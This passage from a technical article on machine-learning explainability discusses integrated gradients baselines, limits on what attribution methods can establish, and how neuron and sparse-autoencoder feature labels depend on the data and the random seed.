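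Another method, Blur IG, starts from a heavily blurred image and gradually sharpens it. The intermediate images look like out-of-focus photos, which are more natural than double exposures, but a network trained only on sharp photos would still have to extrapolate.

### Language models

A language model converts each token, a word or part of a word, into a list of numbers called an embedding. Integrated gradients interpolates between embeddings, and a point halfway between two words' embeddings usually doesn't correspond to any word. Sundararajan and colleagues recommended an all-zero embedding as the baseline. They acknowledged that it isn't a valid input, but argued that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings close to zero, so an all-zero embedding can represent a word with no importance.

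Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, found that integrated gradients works poorly in a current type of language model. They examined the gradients at several points on the path for Llama-3.2. Near the zero baseline, the gradients were large and concentrated on the first few tokens, regardless of meaning. They attribute this to attention sinks, the tendency of such models to attend to the start of a text. Further along the path, words such as "and" often had the largest gradients. The sum therefore mostly reflected the model's response to inputs that hardly resembled text.

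They also removed the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens and measured how far the probability of the correct next token fell. Integrated gradients did best in one of the twelve combinations of six models and two datasets. On one small Gemma model it did far worse than multiplying each embedding by its gradient, but on the Qwen models the two methods were nearly equal.

The comparison has its own weaknesses. It comes from the developers of a competing method, and their main test removed tokens by setting the embeddings to zero, which again gives the model inputs unlike real text. They also approximated the integral with only 20 steps, which may be too few when gradients change sharply near the baseline, so approximation error could explain part of the poor result. *GrAInS* (2025), which uses attributions to steer models, found integrated gradients more reliable than two simpler gradient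 methods on both language and vision-language models.

Some models have a more natural baseline, such as the mask token in the diffusion language model that *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) explains. This model learns to write by filling in hidden tokens. The mask replaces those tokens during training, so the model has learned to treat it as an absence of information. Models that write one token after another have no such token, and both zero embeddings and padding, the filler that brings texts to equal length, are out of distribution for them. Even with a mask baseline, the points between the baseline and the input are mixtures of the mask and a word, which the model has not trained on.

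*Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues, 2025) tested zero, mask, padding and mean embeddings as baselines for RoBERTa, an older model that also learned by filling in masked words. It also describes two alternative paths for text. Sequential integrated gradients replaces one word at a time with the mask and leaves the rest of the sentence intact, which keeps the context realistic but loses completeness. Discretized integrated gradients follows a winding path close to the embeddings of real words. It keeps completeness but requires a search for suitable words, and earlier tests on RoBERTa found no consistent improvement.

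Many studies use a default baseline. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) used the one supplied by Captum, a popular software library. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) used padding tokens for the text and a black image for the picture, and compared the total absolute scores of text and image. That comparison depends partly on whether the padding and the black image are equally uninformative, and there is no obvious way to check this.

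### From single scores to a claim about the model

To find which features matter to the model in general, one has to pool scores over many inputs, which requires a dataset. The pooled scores depend on both the baseline and the inputs chosen.

Averaging the signed scores over a dataset can be useless. Swapping the input and the baseline leaves the line between them unchanged but reverses the sign of x_i − b_i, and therefore of the score. If an analyst computes expected gradients for every record in a dataset and uses the same records as baselines, each pair of records appears once in each direction. Every feature's average score is then exactly zero, whatever the model.

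As with Shapley values, the usual remedy is to average absolute values. Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2022) note in *Summarize with Caution* that many common tools do this. Averaging absolute values discards the direction of the effect, which Morasso and colleagues consider a serious loss in medicine. If a network separates Alzheimer's patients from healthy people, a doctor wants to know whether a larger hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, counts towards disease or health.

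The baseline also affects where in the data a feature seems to matter. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* applied the method to the Lorenz-63 system, a three-variable model of the atmosphere whose state circles two lobes. With the mean state as the baseline, all three variables scored low near the centre. States there are close to the baseline, so x_i − b_i is small and the scores would be low even if the gradients were large.

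Effects can also cancel along a single path, and taking the absolute value of the resulting score does not restore them. The fifth door model, f = x1 + 2·x2 − 2·x1·x2, has a gradient of 1 − 2·x2 with respect to x1. On the line from (0,0) to (1,1), this gradient falls from 1 to −1 and averages zero. The scores are (0, 1), the same as for f = x2, so no averaging over the door data can recover the effect of x1. Adding up absolute gradients instead would give x1 a score of 1/2, but the scores would then total 1.5, while the output changes by only 1.

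## What explanations from a dataset can and cannot establish about other inputs

Permutation importance, partial dependence, Shapley values and integrated gradients query a model at different points and summarise the results in different ways. The same argument limits what each of them can establish about inputs that it didn't query:

1. The explanation depends on the model only through its outputs or gradients at the query points, which the reference data and the method's settings fix. Where a method draws points at random, this holds once the software has drawn them.
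2. The class of possible models, meaning those we can't rule out beforehand, contains functions that agree at all the query points and differ elsewhere.
3. These functions receive the same explanation, so the explanation alone can't tell them apart. A conclusion about inputs where they differ needs a further assumption, for example a limit on how fast the output can change.

The first premise follows from how the methods work. The second depends on the class. If the class is flexible enough, we can write such a function down. Call the query points q1, ..., qm, and let

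g(x) = f(x) + c · ‖x − q1‖² · ‖x − q2‖² · ... · ‖x − qm‖²,

where ‖x − q‖ is the distance from x to q. At each query point one of the factors is zero, so g equals f. The gradients agree there too, because a squared distance has zero slope at its minimum. At every other input the two functions differ, and a large c makes the difference as large as we like. (In theory integrated gradients uses a whole line of points, but the software uses a finite number.)

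The second premise fails for linear functions. If we know that f is linear in d features, its outputs at d + 1 suitably spread points determine all its coefficients, and therefore its output everywhere.

The door models also showed the reverse problem. They made the same predictions on all real data but received different explanations. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example, in which the data lie on the diagonal of a square and the model is constant within each cell of a grid. Changing the model's outputs in cells that contain no data changes the marginal Shapley values but none of the predictions on the diagonal. Developers can deliberately build models that receive misleading explanations, but the argument applies equally to models built without that intent.

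### What the summary discards

Two models whose outputs differ at the query points can also receive the same explanation. The table lists the earlier results for the four door models. Each pair gives the scores of x1 and x2, except for partial dependence, where it gives the values of the x1 curve at 0 and 1.

| Explanation | f = x1 | f = x2 | x1 AND x2 | x1 OR x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance, marginal | (1/2, 0) | (0, 1/2) | (1/4, 1/4) | (1/4, 1/4) |
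| Partial dependence on x1 | (0, 1) | (1/2, 1/2) | (0, 1/2) | (1/2, 1) |
| Shapley values at (1,1), marginal | (1/2, 0) | (0, 1/2) | (1/4, 1/4) | (1/4, 1/4) |
| Integrated gradients at (1,1), baseline (0,0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) |

Only partial dependence separates AND from OR. The other three methods get different outputs or gradients from the two models, but averaging removes the difference. Keeping the individual outputs would help, but more queries of the same kind would not. With conditional sampling, permutation importance and Shapley values can't separate any of the four models from one another.

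*Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) compares explanations to statistics such as the mean, since both reduce a complicated object to a few numbers. Günther and colleagues point out that, for a model with d features, the Shapley values give d equations for 2^d − 1 unknown averages. With ten features, that is ten equations for 1,023 unknowns.

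### When attributions do no better than guessing

The argument so far doesn't show that the questions people actually ask are among those an explanation leaves open. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that many of them are, for any attribution method that meets two conditions:

- **Completeness.** The scores add up to f(x) minus the average output over the baseline or background data.
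- **Linearity.** If the model is a sum of separate functions of its features, each feature's score is the one it would get from its own function alone.

Integrated gradients and marginal Shapley values meet both. Conditional Shapley values violate linearity when features are dependent. For example, under f = x1 they give x2 a score of 1/4 in the door data, although x2 contributes nothing to the sum.

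The task is to infer how the output responds to a small change in one feature. For example, a loan applicant wants to know whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower her predicted risk of default. She has two hypotheses about the model's behaviour near her current income. After seeing the attribution, she picks one by any rule she likes, including a random one.

The theorem makes two assumptions. Some of the baseline data must lie outside the range of incomes she asks about. The class of possible models must also contain functions that follow either hypothesis inside that range and consist of joined linear pieces outside it, which neural networks of moderate size can represent. Then every rule satisfies

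specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Specificity is the lowest probability of choosing the first hypothesis across all models for which it is true, and sensitivity is the lowest probability of choosing the second across all models for which that one is true. Flipping a fair coin and ignoring the attribution gives 0.5 for both, while always picking the second hypothesis gives a specificity of 0 and a sensitivity of 1. Both pairs add up to 1, and no rule based on the attribution has a higher total, which is what "no better than random guessing" means here.

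Suppose a model has one feature, the input is 5, the baseline is 0, and we ask about values from 4 to 6. Models A and B both output 0.5 at the input, but between 4 and 6, A's output rises by 0.1 per unit while B's falls by 0.1 per unit. Both can still output 0.2 at the baseline, because it lies outside this range. By completeness, the feature's score is then 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 in both models, so a positive score doesn't show whether raising the feature raises the output. A third model could match A between 4 and 6 but output 0.9 at the baseline, and its score would be −0.4. The same construction works with more features if the models ignore all the others, because linearity then keeps this feature's score the same.

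Bilodeau and colleagues apply this to a conclusion from a study of clinical trials, that eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero had no effect on patients' relative survival. That conclusion may be true, but it doesn't follow from the Shapley values.

The theorem is about the worst case. A rule has to work for every model in the class, so a single pair of models is enough to make it fail, even though such pairs might be rare among real networks. The researchers therefore also looked at averages, using the functions f(x) = a·xⁿ − x for a fixed n of at least 2. They drew a from a standard normal distribution and explained the output at x = 1. For a wide range of baselines, the sign of the score differed from the sign of the slope in between 25% and 50% of cases.

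They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. At 20 test inputs per network, they moved single features up and down by as much as 10% of their range. They then checked whether the attributions predicted which direction gave the higher output, and which features the output was most sensitive to. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all experiments. Plain gradients and two other local methods did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but no method did well on images.

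These tasks concern small changes, while SHAP and integrated gradients explain the difference from a baseline that may be far away. The results are strong evidence against using the scores to advise someone on small changes, but they don't show that the scores divide up that difference incorrectly.

The theorem doesn't apply to some methods and models. For linear models, common attribution methods recover the behaviour correctly. The plain gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes, because it doesn't depend on a distant baseline. One can also skip attribution and run the model at many values of the feature. If the output can change by at most L per unit, an effect of size ε must extend over a stretch of at least ε/L, so random queries will eventually land in it. For ten pixels that might contain a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a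 1% change in output with over 90% probability and no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features. The limit L is a further assumption of the kind the general argument requires. It doesn't make the attribution methods reliable, since the theorem still holds when all models in the class obey the limit.

### Why no local approximation is best everywhere

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight popular methods all fit a linear function to the model around one input. The eight include integrated gradients, KernelSHAP and LIME, which fits a simple model to the outputs for altered copies of the input. The methods differ in how they alter the input, which defines the neighbourhood where the function is fitted, and in how they measure the mismatch between the function and the model.

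Let G be the class of simple functions that can serve as explanations of the model f, and let d(f, G) be the smallest worst-case error that any of them can achieve over all inputs. By the theorem, however well an explanation fits f in one neighbourhood, there is another in which its worst error is at least d(f, G). This is because the explanation's error at the input where it fits worst is at least d(f, G) by definition, so the bound holds in any neighbourhood that contains that input.

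For example, let f(x) = x² on the range from 0 to 2. The best straight line is 2x − 0.5, whose largest error is 0.5, so d(f, G) = 0.5. The gradient at x = 1 gives the line 2x − 1. This line is within 0.01 of f between x = 0.9 and x = 1.1, but at x = 2 it gives 3 instead of 4. If f is itself linear, d(f, G) is zero and the theorem imposes no limit.

The theorem doesn't show how far away the bad neighbourhood is, or whether the inputs in it matter to anyone. The accompanying experiment is more useful in practice. Han and colleagues explained a neural network that predicts a country's life expectancy from 20 features, and tested how well each method identified unimportant features. When the test set features to zero, KernelSHAP, LIME and integrated gradients were among the best. When it added random noise instead, plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of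 the input, did best. As in Sturmfels and colleagues' pixel tests, the benchmark favoured methods that alter inputs in the same way as the test.

Methods that only switch a feature on and off can miss its effect. For example, if f(x) = sin(πx), the output is zero at both the baseline x = 0 and the input x = 1. The feature therefore seems to do nothing, although the output reaches 1 at x = 0.5.

### Are trained models so arbitrary?

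One objection is that training doesn't produce arbitrary functions. The function g above takes enormous values a short distance from the query points, and no ordinary training run would produce it. This is a good objection, because the second premise becomes less plausible as we learn more about the class, but anyone who raises it has to specify which functions training rules out.

Günther and colleagues work out which restrictions are enough. They take all functions in a class that match the prediction f(x), then the subset that also receives the same explanation. To compare the two sets, they draw n inputs, label each +1 or −1 by coin flip, and measure how closely the best function in each set can match the labels on average. This measure of flexibility is called Rademacher complexity. They call an explanation informative if it lowers this complexity.

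A gradient is not informative for the class of all differentiable functions with outputs between −1 and 1. It becomes informative if both the slope and how fast the slope changes are limited. Marginal Shapley values are not informative for decision trees of unlimited depth, but they are for trees of limited depth if n is large enough.

An uninformative explanation can still convey a fact about the model, so the researchers go too far in concluding that it reveals nothing tangible about the function. By efficiency, the Shapley values and f(x) together determine the model's average output. But a deep tree can have that average and still fit any labels on a finite sample, so knowing the average doesn't reduce the complexity or help to predict the model's output at another input.

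The kind of restriction also matters. A model can be almost linear overall and still have useless gradients. For example, the function x + 0.01·sin(1000x) never differs from x by more than 0.01, but its slope varies between −9 and 11. A limit on how fast the slope changes is more helpful. If the slope changes by at most β per unit of distance, then at a distance r from the input, the output is within βr²/2 of the value predicted from the gradient. With β = 0.1, the error is at most 0.05 at a distance of 1, but it can reach 0.8 at a distance of 4, which makes the prediction worthless if the output is a probability.

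Evidence for such a limit has to come from the network's design, its training or additional queries. Training alone doesn't guarantee similar behaviour away from the data. In Hooker and Mentch's simulation, 100 networks trained on the same kind of data disagreed more on inputs further from that data. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers disclose such properties along with the explanation. They doubt that local explanations without this disclosure are suitable for audits or for the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU's AI Act.

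Another way to restrict the class is to choose a simple model from the start. Molnar and colleagues recommend this whenever the loss of accuracy is negligible. They cite a study in which random forests, gradient boosting and neural networks predicted abnormal fetal growth no better than logistic regression. A simple model's behaviour at new inputs is easier to describe, but its predictions there can still be wrong.

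### Querying more inputs

Unlike someone who studies nature, an analyst with access to a model can run it on any input. More queries reduce the set of inputs to which the argument applies, but the argument still holds for the inputs that remain.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues constructed a function on a ring in the plane that depends on x1, even though x1 has a marginal Shapley value of zero at every point of the ring. They prove that if a feature's value is zero on the whole extended support, which contains every combination of the individual features' values, the feature has no effect there. With suitable sampling, a small average Shapley value also limits the error from discarding the feature. In practice, the analyst shuffles each column of the data independently before running KernelSHAP.

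The door model f = x1 + 2·x2 − 2·x1·x2 shows why this works. Its Shapley value for x1 is zero at (0,0) and (1,1), but 1/2 at (1,0) and (0,1), so including (1,0) and (0,1) reveals that the model depends on x1.

The guarantee does not extend to values outside the range of the data. Within that range, the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of features. Thirty yes-or-no features have more than a billion combinations, so any feasible sample covers only a tiny fraction of them. The test can also be stricter than necessary. Under f = x1, the first sensor has a high score, even though the second could replace it without changing any prediction as long as both sensors work.

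Some explanations describe a whole region of inputs. An anchor is a rule such as "age over 70 and blood pressure over 160", together with the share of inputs satisfying it that get the same predicted class as the input in question. If that share is 100%, the anchor is informative in the sense of Günther and colleagues, even for trees of unlimited depth. If the share is lower, the anchor is not informative for such trees, because a deep tree can fit any finite sample in the region and still have the stated share. Finding no exception among 1,000 sampled inputs does not show that the share is 100%.

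### Questions about the same distribution

The limit on what a dataset can establish about other inputs matters little to the many users who only want to know how the model behaves on inputs like those in the data. In at least 95% of random samples of 1,000 test records, a fixed model's measured accuracy is within 4.3 percentage points of its accuracy on the distribution the records come from. This follows from Hoeffding's inequality and holds however complicated the model is.

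Like an opinion poll, an explanation computed from a sample supports conclusions about the population the sample came from. Those conclusions can be wrong when someone applies them to another hospital or reads an average as a statement about every patient. With marginal sampling, many query points also fall outside the distribution that the records came from.

Analysts may not notice this. Molnar and colleagues warn that features can depend on each other strongly and still have a correlation near zero, as the coordinates of points on a ring do. They recommend using at least one measure that also detects non-linear dependence. The explanation methods return a plausible-looking result either way, without a warning.

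### Imperfect methods in practice

Molnar, the first author of that survey, defends the routine use of these methods in the Mindful Modeler essay *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* He accepts the criticisms as guidance for research but rejects "explainability perfectionism", the view that nobody should use a method until researchers have settled exactly what it measures. He judges a method by whether it does more good than harm, which one harmful scenario isn't enough to determine.

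In his experience, partial dependence and ALE curves usually look similar even when features are correlated, and permutation importance, partial dependence and SHAP tend to give a coherent picture. He calls this evidence anecdotal and thinks measuring the net benefit is infeasible because it would require a representative sample of real applications. Agreement between methods is weaker evidence if they share query points. In the door example, permutation importance and Shapley values both make AND and OR look alike.

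Molnar's theoretical examples are linear and additive models, for which SHAP values plotted against a feature reproduce its line or curve. This is correct and compatible with the negative results. Each SHAP value gives the height of the curve at one observed value, and many of them trace it across the data. Between and beyond those values, the reader has to assume that the curve is smooth. Molnar's position is reasonable for exploring a model or looking for bugs, where a misleading result wastes some time, but it is much less convincing when the explanation is the main evidence for a decision about someone's loan.

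### A simulation by Bank of England staff

In *Explainability in machine learning* (June 2026), Cickovic and Serafino tested popular methods on data with known coefficients. They work at the Bank of England and published the results on its staff blog, which presents their views, not necessarily the Bank's.

They generated two datasets, each with 50,000 rows, 50 features and a target that was a weighted sum of the features plus noise. The features were independent in one dataset and mostly weakly correlated in the other (median absolute correlation of about 0.20). They trained a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient boosting model and a neural network on each dataset, and explained the models with SHAP, LIME, partial dependence and permutation importance. They compared the resulting feature rankings with the ranking of the true weights, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical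 orders and negative for largely reversed ones. They repeated this 500 times and reported the results for the top ten features.

With independent features, all methods scored close to 1. With correlated features, the median score typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and some runs had negative scores. In many runs, one of the three most important features dropped far down the ranking or out of the top ten.

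The decline is worrying because the correlations were ordinary. But the experiment compares the explanation with the process that generated the data, so it combines errors in the model with errors in the explanation. By the earlier theorem, a feature's average permutation score in linear regression depends only on its fitted coefficient and its spread. Correlation can't directly change how these scores rank the features, though it can make the coefficients harder to estimate, so a ranking that differs from the one implied by the true coefficients may still describe the fitted model correctly.

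*Explainable AI needs formalization* raises a related criticism, listing all four methods in the table above among those that assign importance to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the target. For example, suppose x1 is a signal plus some interference, x2 is the interference alone, and the target is the signal. The model x1 − x2 predicts the target perfectly only because it subtracts x2, although x2 by itself carries no information about the target. A non-zero score for x2 correctly reflects the model's use of x2, but would mislead anyone who took it to mean that x2 is associated with the target.

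Cickovic and Serafino recommend reporting scores for groups of related features and examining how outputs change under structured "what if" variations. Molnar and colleagues also favour scoring features in groups, particularly when features are highly correlated within groups but not between them. If we shuffle both door readings together, each record receives another record's complete pair, so every query point is (0,0) or (1,1). The loss rises by 1/2 for all four models, which shows that they rely on the pair but not how they use each sensor.

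### Wording a claim that stays within its data

Bordt and colleagues compare misreading explanations to misreading p-values, which people often mistake for the probability that a hypothesis is true. They argue that attribution methods are especially easy to misread. These methods are all meant to measure which features are "important", but their results differ so much that they can't all be measuring the same thing. It is safer to describe the calculation than to use the word "important".

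A careful claim names the model, the reference data, how the method altered the inputs, and the summary. Molnar and colleagues add that analysts should state their goal before the analysis and report the uncertainty. If the claim is about the relationship in the data and not about one fixed model, the uncertainty has to include retraining. For the four methods, with invented numbers, this could look as follows:

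- **Permutation importance.** Instead of "the model doesn't use blood pressure", write "shuffling blood pressure among 500 patients from our 2025 records raised the model's error rate by less than 0.1 percentage points".
- **Partial dependence.** Instead of "a higher BMI raises the predicted risk", write "when we set the BMI of these 500 patients to 35 instead of 25 and kept their other values, the average predicted risk was 4 points higher". If the individual curves point in different directions, say so.
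- **Shapley values.** Instead of "her low income caused the rejection", write "compared with the average prediction for 1,000 recent applicants, marginal sampling assigns 0.12 of her higher predicted risk to income". This doesn't tell her what would happen if she earned more, so the bank should run the model with a higher income and any other entries that would change with it.
- **Integrated gradients.** Instead of "the network looks at the beak", write "relative to a black image, the pixels of the beak account for 0.3 of the increase in the output for this photo".

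A claim extended to other inputs should come with the assumption that connects them to the reference data and, if possible, a test. For example, a hospital might write that it expects blood pressure to matter just as little at a second site because the patients there are of similar age and health, and that it repeated the calculation on 200 of that site's records.

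## Neurons and learned features: meanings read from the examples that activate them

Mechanistic interpretability studies what happens between a model's input and its output. As a language model processes a text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations, and a neuron is one position in that list. Researchers would like to say what a neuron represents, for example that it detects questions about music. The usual way to find such a label starts from a dataset, as the earlier methods do:

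1. Choose a corpus, a collection of texts, as the reference data.
2. Run the model on every text and record the neuron's activation.
3. Sort the texts by activation and keep the top few, often ten.
4. Name what those texts have in common.

The procedure also works for a direction, which is a weighted combination of neurons. Its activation is the weighted sum of their activations.

People once labelled neurons by hand, but a language model can now label thousands of them. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) used gpt-5-mini to describe what a neuron responds to, based on the passages where it activates, and to grade whether all the examples fit the description. A common check is to have another language model use the label to predict the neuron's activation on new texts. If those texts come from the same corpus as the examples, a label that is right only for that corpus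 can pass.

Suppose a neuron activates strongly on both recipes and football reports. In a corpus of cookbooks, the ten texts that activate it most are all recipes, and in a corpus of sports pages they are all football reports. A label based on either set would fit those ten texts but describe only part of what activates the neuron.

### One neuron with three apparent meanings

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) were the first to demonstrate this problem clearly. They used 624,712 sentences from four corpora: questions from Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each sentence, they took the 768 activations in the final layer of BERT, an early language model, for a token that stands for the whole sentence.

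In the Quora dataset, the sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly were questions about the meaning of songs. In the question-answering passages, they began with a date and described a historical event. In the novels, they were about characters taking a document out of a briefcase or a business card out of a pocket. Someone who had seen only one of these datasets would have had no reason to doubt the label they gave the neuron.

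To find out how common this is, annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set contained top sentences or a random selection. Some of the top sentences belonged to neurons and others to directions with randomly drawn weights.

| Source of the ten sentences | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 80% | 8% |
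| Random directions | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora. Random directions produced patterns about as often as neurons did, so finding a pattern is not evidence that the model uses that neuron to represent that pattern.

The samples are small, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the study gave no confidence intervals. If we treat the sets as independent, a standard 95% interval runs from about 61% to 91% for the neurons and from 6% to 31% for the random sentences. The difference between top sentences and random ones is clear, but the data can't show whether neurons are slightly better or worse than random directions.

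### Why almost any direction looks meaningful

Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons. First, the corpora occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, so the top sentences for one neuron come from a different region in each corpus. A linear classifier could identify which corpus a sentence came from with high accuracy.

Second, BERT gives similar sentences similar activations. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore often close together and share a topic, even if the direction is unrelated to it. In the same way, the ten northernmost towns in a country may all be fishing ports, although going north from an inland town doesn't generally lead to more fishing.

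The researchers tested this by comparing the distances among the top sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours. The two sets overlapped more when annotators had found a pattern than when they hadn't (average scores of 0.026 and 0.010). This supports the explanation, but the scores are so low that it is hard to say how many of the patterns it accounts for.

The third reason is that people see patterns that aren't there. One annotator reported 0.56 patterns per direction and another 1.6.

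A few unusual sentences also appeared repeatedly in the top ten. The most distant 1% of the Quora questions filled 48% of those places, but the illusion persisted when the researchers removed these questions.

They then distinguish three ways in which a model can represent a concept:

- A global concept has a direction along which it becomes more common from any starting point.
- A dataset-level concept also has a direction, but only within the region where the texts of one corpus lie.
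- A local concept is a cluster. Sentences about mathematics may lie close together without any direction along which sentences become more mathematical.

To look for global concepts, they sorted each corpus by a neuron's activation, divided it into five groups, and checked whether a given word's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. It did for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs in each corpus, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed such a trend in all four corpora. If trends were independent across corpora, about 0.5% would, so BERT seems to have some global directions. But most trends found in one corpus are missing from at least one of the others.

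The study covers only whole sentences and the final layer of one model, apart from an informal look at two earlier layers. Its main advice is to test a label on several datasets. That advice applies more widely, and *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) repeats it.

### Why sparse autoencoders depend on data twice

Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, like the one for recipes and football. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to separate these concepts. It is a second network that rewrites a model's activations h as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

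z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line, the encoder, computes the latents z, and the function σ helps keep most of them at zero. The second line, the decoder, adds the directions of the active latents to reconstruct h. These directions are the columns of W_dec and form the dictionary. Training makes the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖² small while allowing only a few active latents per token.

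*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that first appeared in 2024, found that latents are easier to label than neurons. A language model labelled 100 random latents and 100 random neurons, then predicted their activations on held-out text. Its predictions were significantly better for the latents. Most latents also did not closely match any single neuron, as 82% of those examined had a correlation of 0.3 or less with every neuron in the preceding layers.

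The choice of data matters first in training, because it determines which latents exist. An SAE can't learn a feature that is missing from its training sample, however often training repeats the sample. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov, 2026) gives the chance that a feature occurring with probability p never appears among U independent activations as (1 − p)^U. A feature that occurs once per million tokens has a 37% chance of being missing from a sample of one million tokens, but only a 0.005% chance of being missing from ten million. Tokens from the same text are not independent, so the formula is only a guide.

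The choice matters again once the dictionary is fixed, because each latent, like a neuron, is labelled from its top examples in some corpus. These examples also tend to be clearer than the rest. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), people had to spot the one text that did not belong among several that activated a latent. They were right 65% of the time overall, but 78% when the texts came from the highest activation levels. A label based on the top ten examples may therefore describe weaker activations less well.

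### Web text against chat

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, measured how the choice of training data affects an SAE. They trained two SAEs on the same layer of a small chat model, Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, with identical settings, 32,768 latents and 400 million tokens each. One used the Pile, which is mostly web text, and the other used LmSys-Chat-1M, which contains conversations with chatbots. They then tested both SAEs on both kinds of text.

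| Training data | Test data | Active latents per token | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 57 | 81.2% |
| Web text | Chat | 75 | 75.4% |
| Web text | Web text | 63 | 80.8% |
| Chat | Web text | 71 | 74.2% |

On unfamiliar text, each SAE used more latents and explained less of the variance. The gap of about six percentage points is an average over all tokens, so the gap for a particular concept can be much larger.

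One such concept is the model's refusal of harmful requests. Earlier work had found a "refusal direction" by subtracting the model's average activations on harmless instructions from those on harmful ones. When the researchers tried to reconstruct this direction from a limited number of latents, they needed more than 32 latents from the web-text SAE to do better than a single latent from the chat SAE.

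The labels differed too. The most important chat latent activated at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. One of the top three web-text latents activated on line breaks, often in texts about chemistry. Kissane and colleagues suggest that harmful instructions are so rare in web text that an SAE trained on it is unlikely to learn a latent for them.

The training data mattered even more than the version of the model. An SAE trained on the base model's activations on chat data reconstructed the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model's activations on web text. These are preliminary results from one small model and an older type of SAE. Each combination of model and dataset had only one SAE, so chance in training could also explain part of each difference.

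### The same data with another random seed

A number called the seed sets the random weights from which SAE training starts. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the seed, keeping the data and their order the same. They then paired each latent in one SAE with a unique latent in the other, choosing the pairs so that their directions were as similar as possible on average. They did this once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if both matchings gave it the same counterpart with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

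By this standard, two SAEs with 32,768 latents on the small model Pythia 160M shared 42% of their latents, and two with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Among nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight.

Many of the unshared latents still had good labels. One of them activated on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1 in a test of how well it predicted the latent's activations. The closest available match in the other SAE responded to fragments of words. A good label is therefore not evidence that a second training run would find the same latent.

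An SAE's dictionary depends on the seed and on the data for different reasons. A different dataset changes the average error that training minimises, so even perfect training could give a different dictionary. A different seed leaves that objective unchanged, but training ends at another of its many local optima. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls an SAE identifiable if independent runs on unlimited data are guaranteed to give approximately the same dictionary and latents, apart from their order and sign. The definition assumes that both runs draw on the same distribution, so an identifiable SAE could still find different features in web text and chat.

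### Unstable latents in a stable subspace

To study the latents that don't reappear, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents each on the same GPT-2 activations and counted how often each latent had a close counterpart in the other runs. About 52% of latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 30% for Llama, because that figure came from a different model, SAEs eight times as wide and a stricter matching rule.

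Removing the stable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing the unstable ones, even though the researchers removed four unstable latents for every stable one. They chose this ratio because the unstable latents were active less often. The labels of unstable latents tended to describe superficial features of the text. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of them, compared with 11% for stable latents.

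These latents changed individually from run to run, but together they covered much the same lower-dimensional part of the activation space. Similarly, two people can describe positions on the same flat field with different pairs of axes. To test whether this freedom to choose axes could make latents unstable, Gerasimov and colleagues created artificial data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features in a single plane and the other 80 unrestricted. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, while latents for the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

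The experiment shows that such a plane is enough to cause instability, but Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that it explains every unstable latent in a real model. When such a plane is the cause, a claim about the whole plane is more reproducible than a claim about one latent in it.

They also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing about language. Some of the labels still scored highly, much as random directions in BERT had seemed meaningful to annotators. But the share of stable latents fell sharply, so retraining the SAEs revealed a problem that could not be seen from the labels alone.

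### How much data an SAE needs

Longer training reduces the dependence on the seed but doesn't remove it. In the GPT-2 experiments, the share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8% after ten billion tokens.

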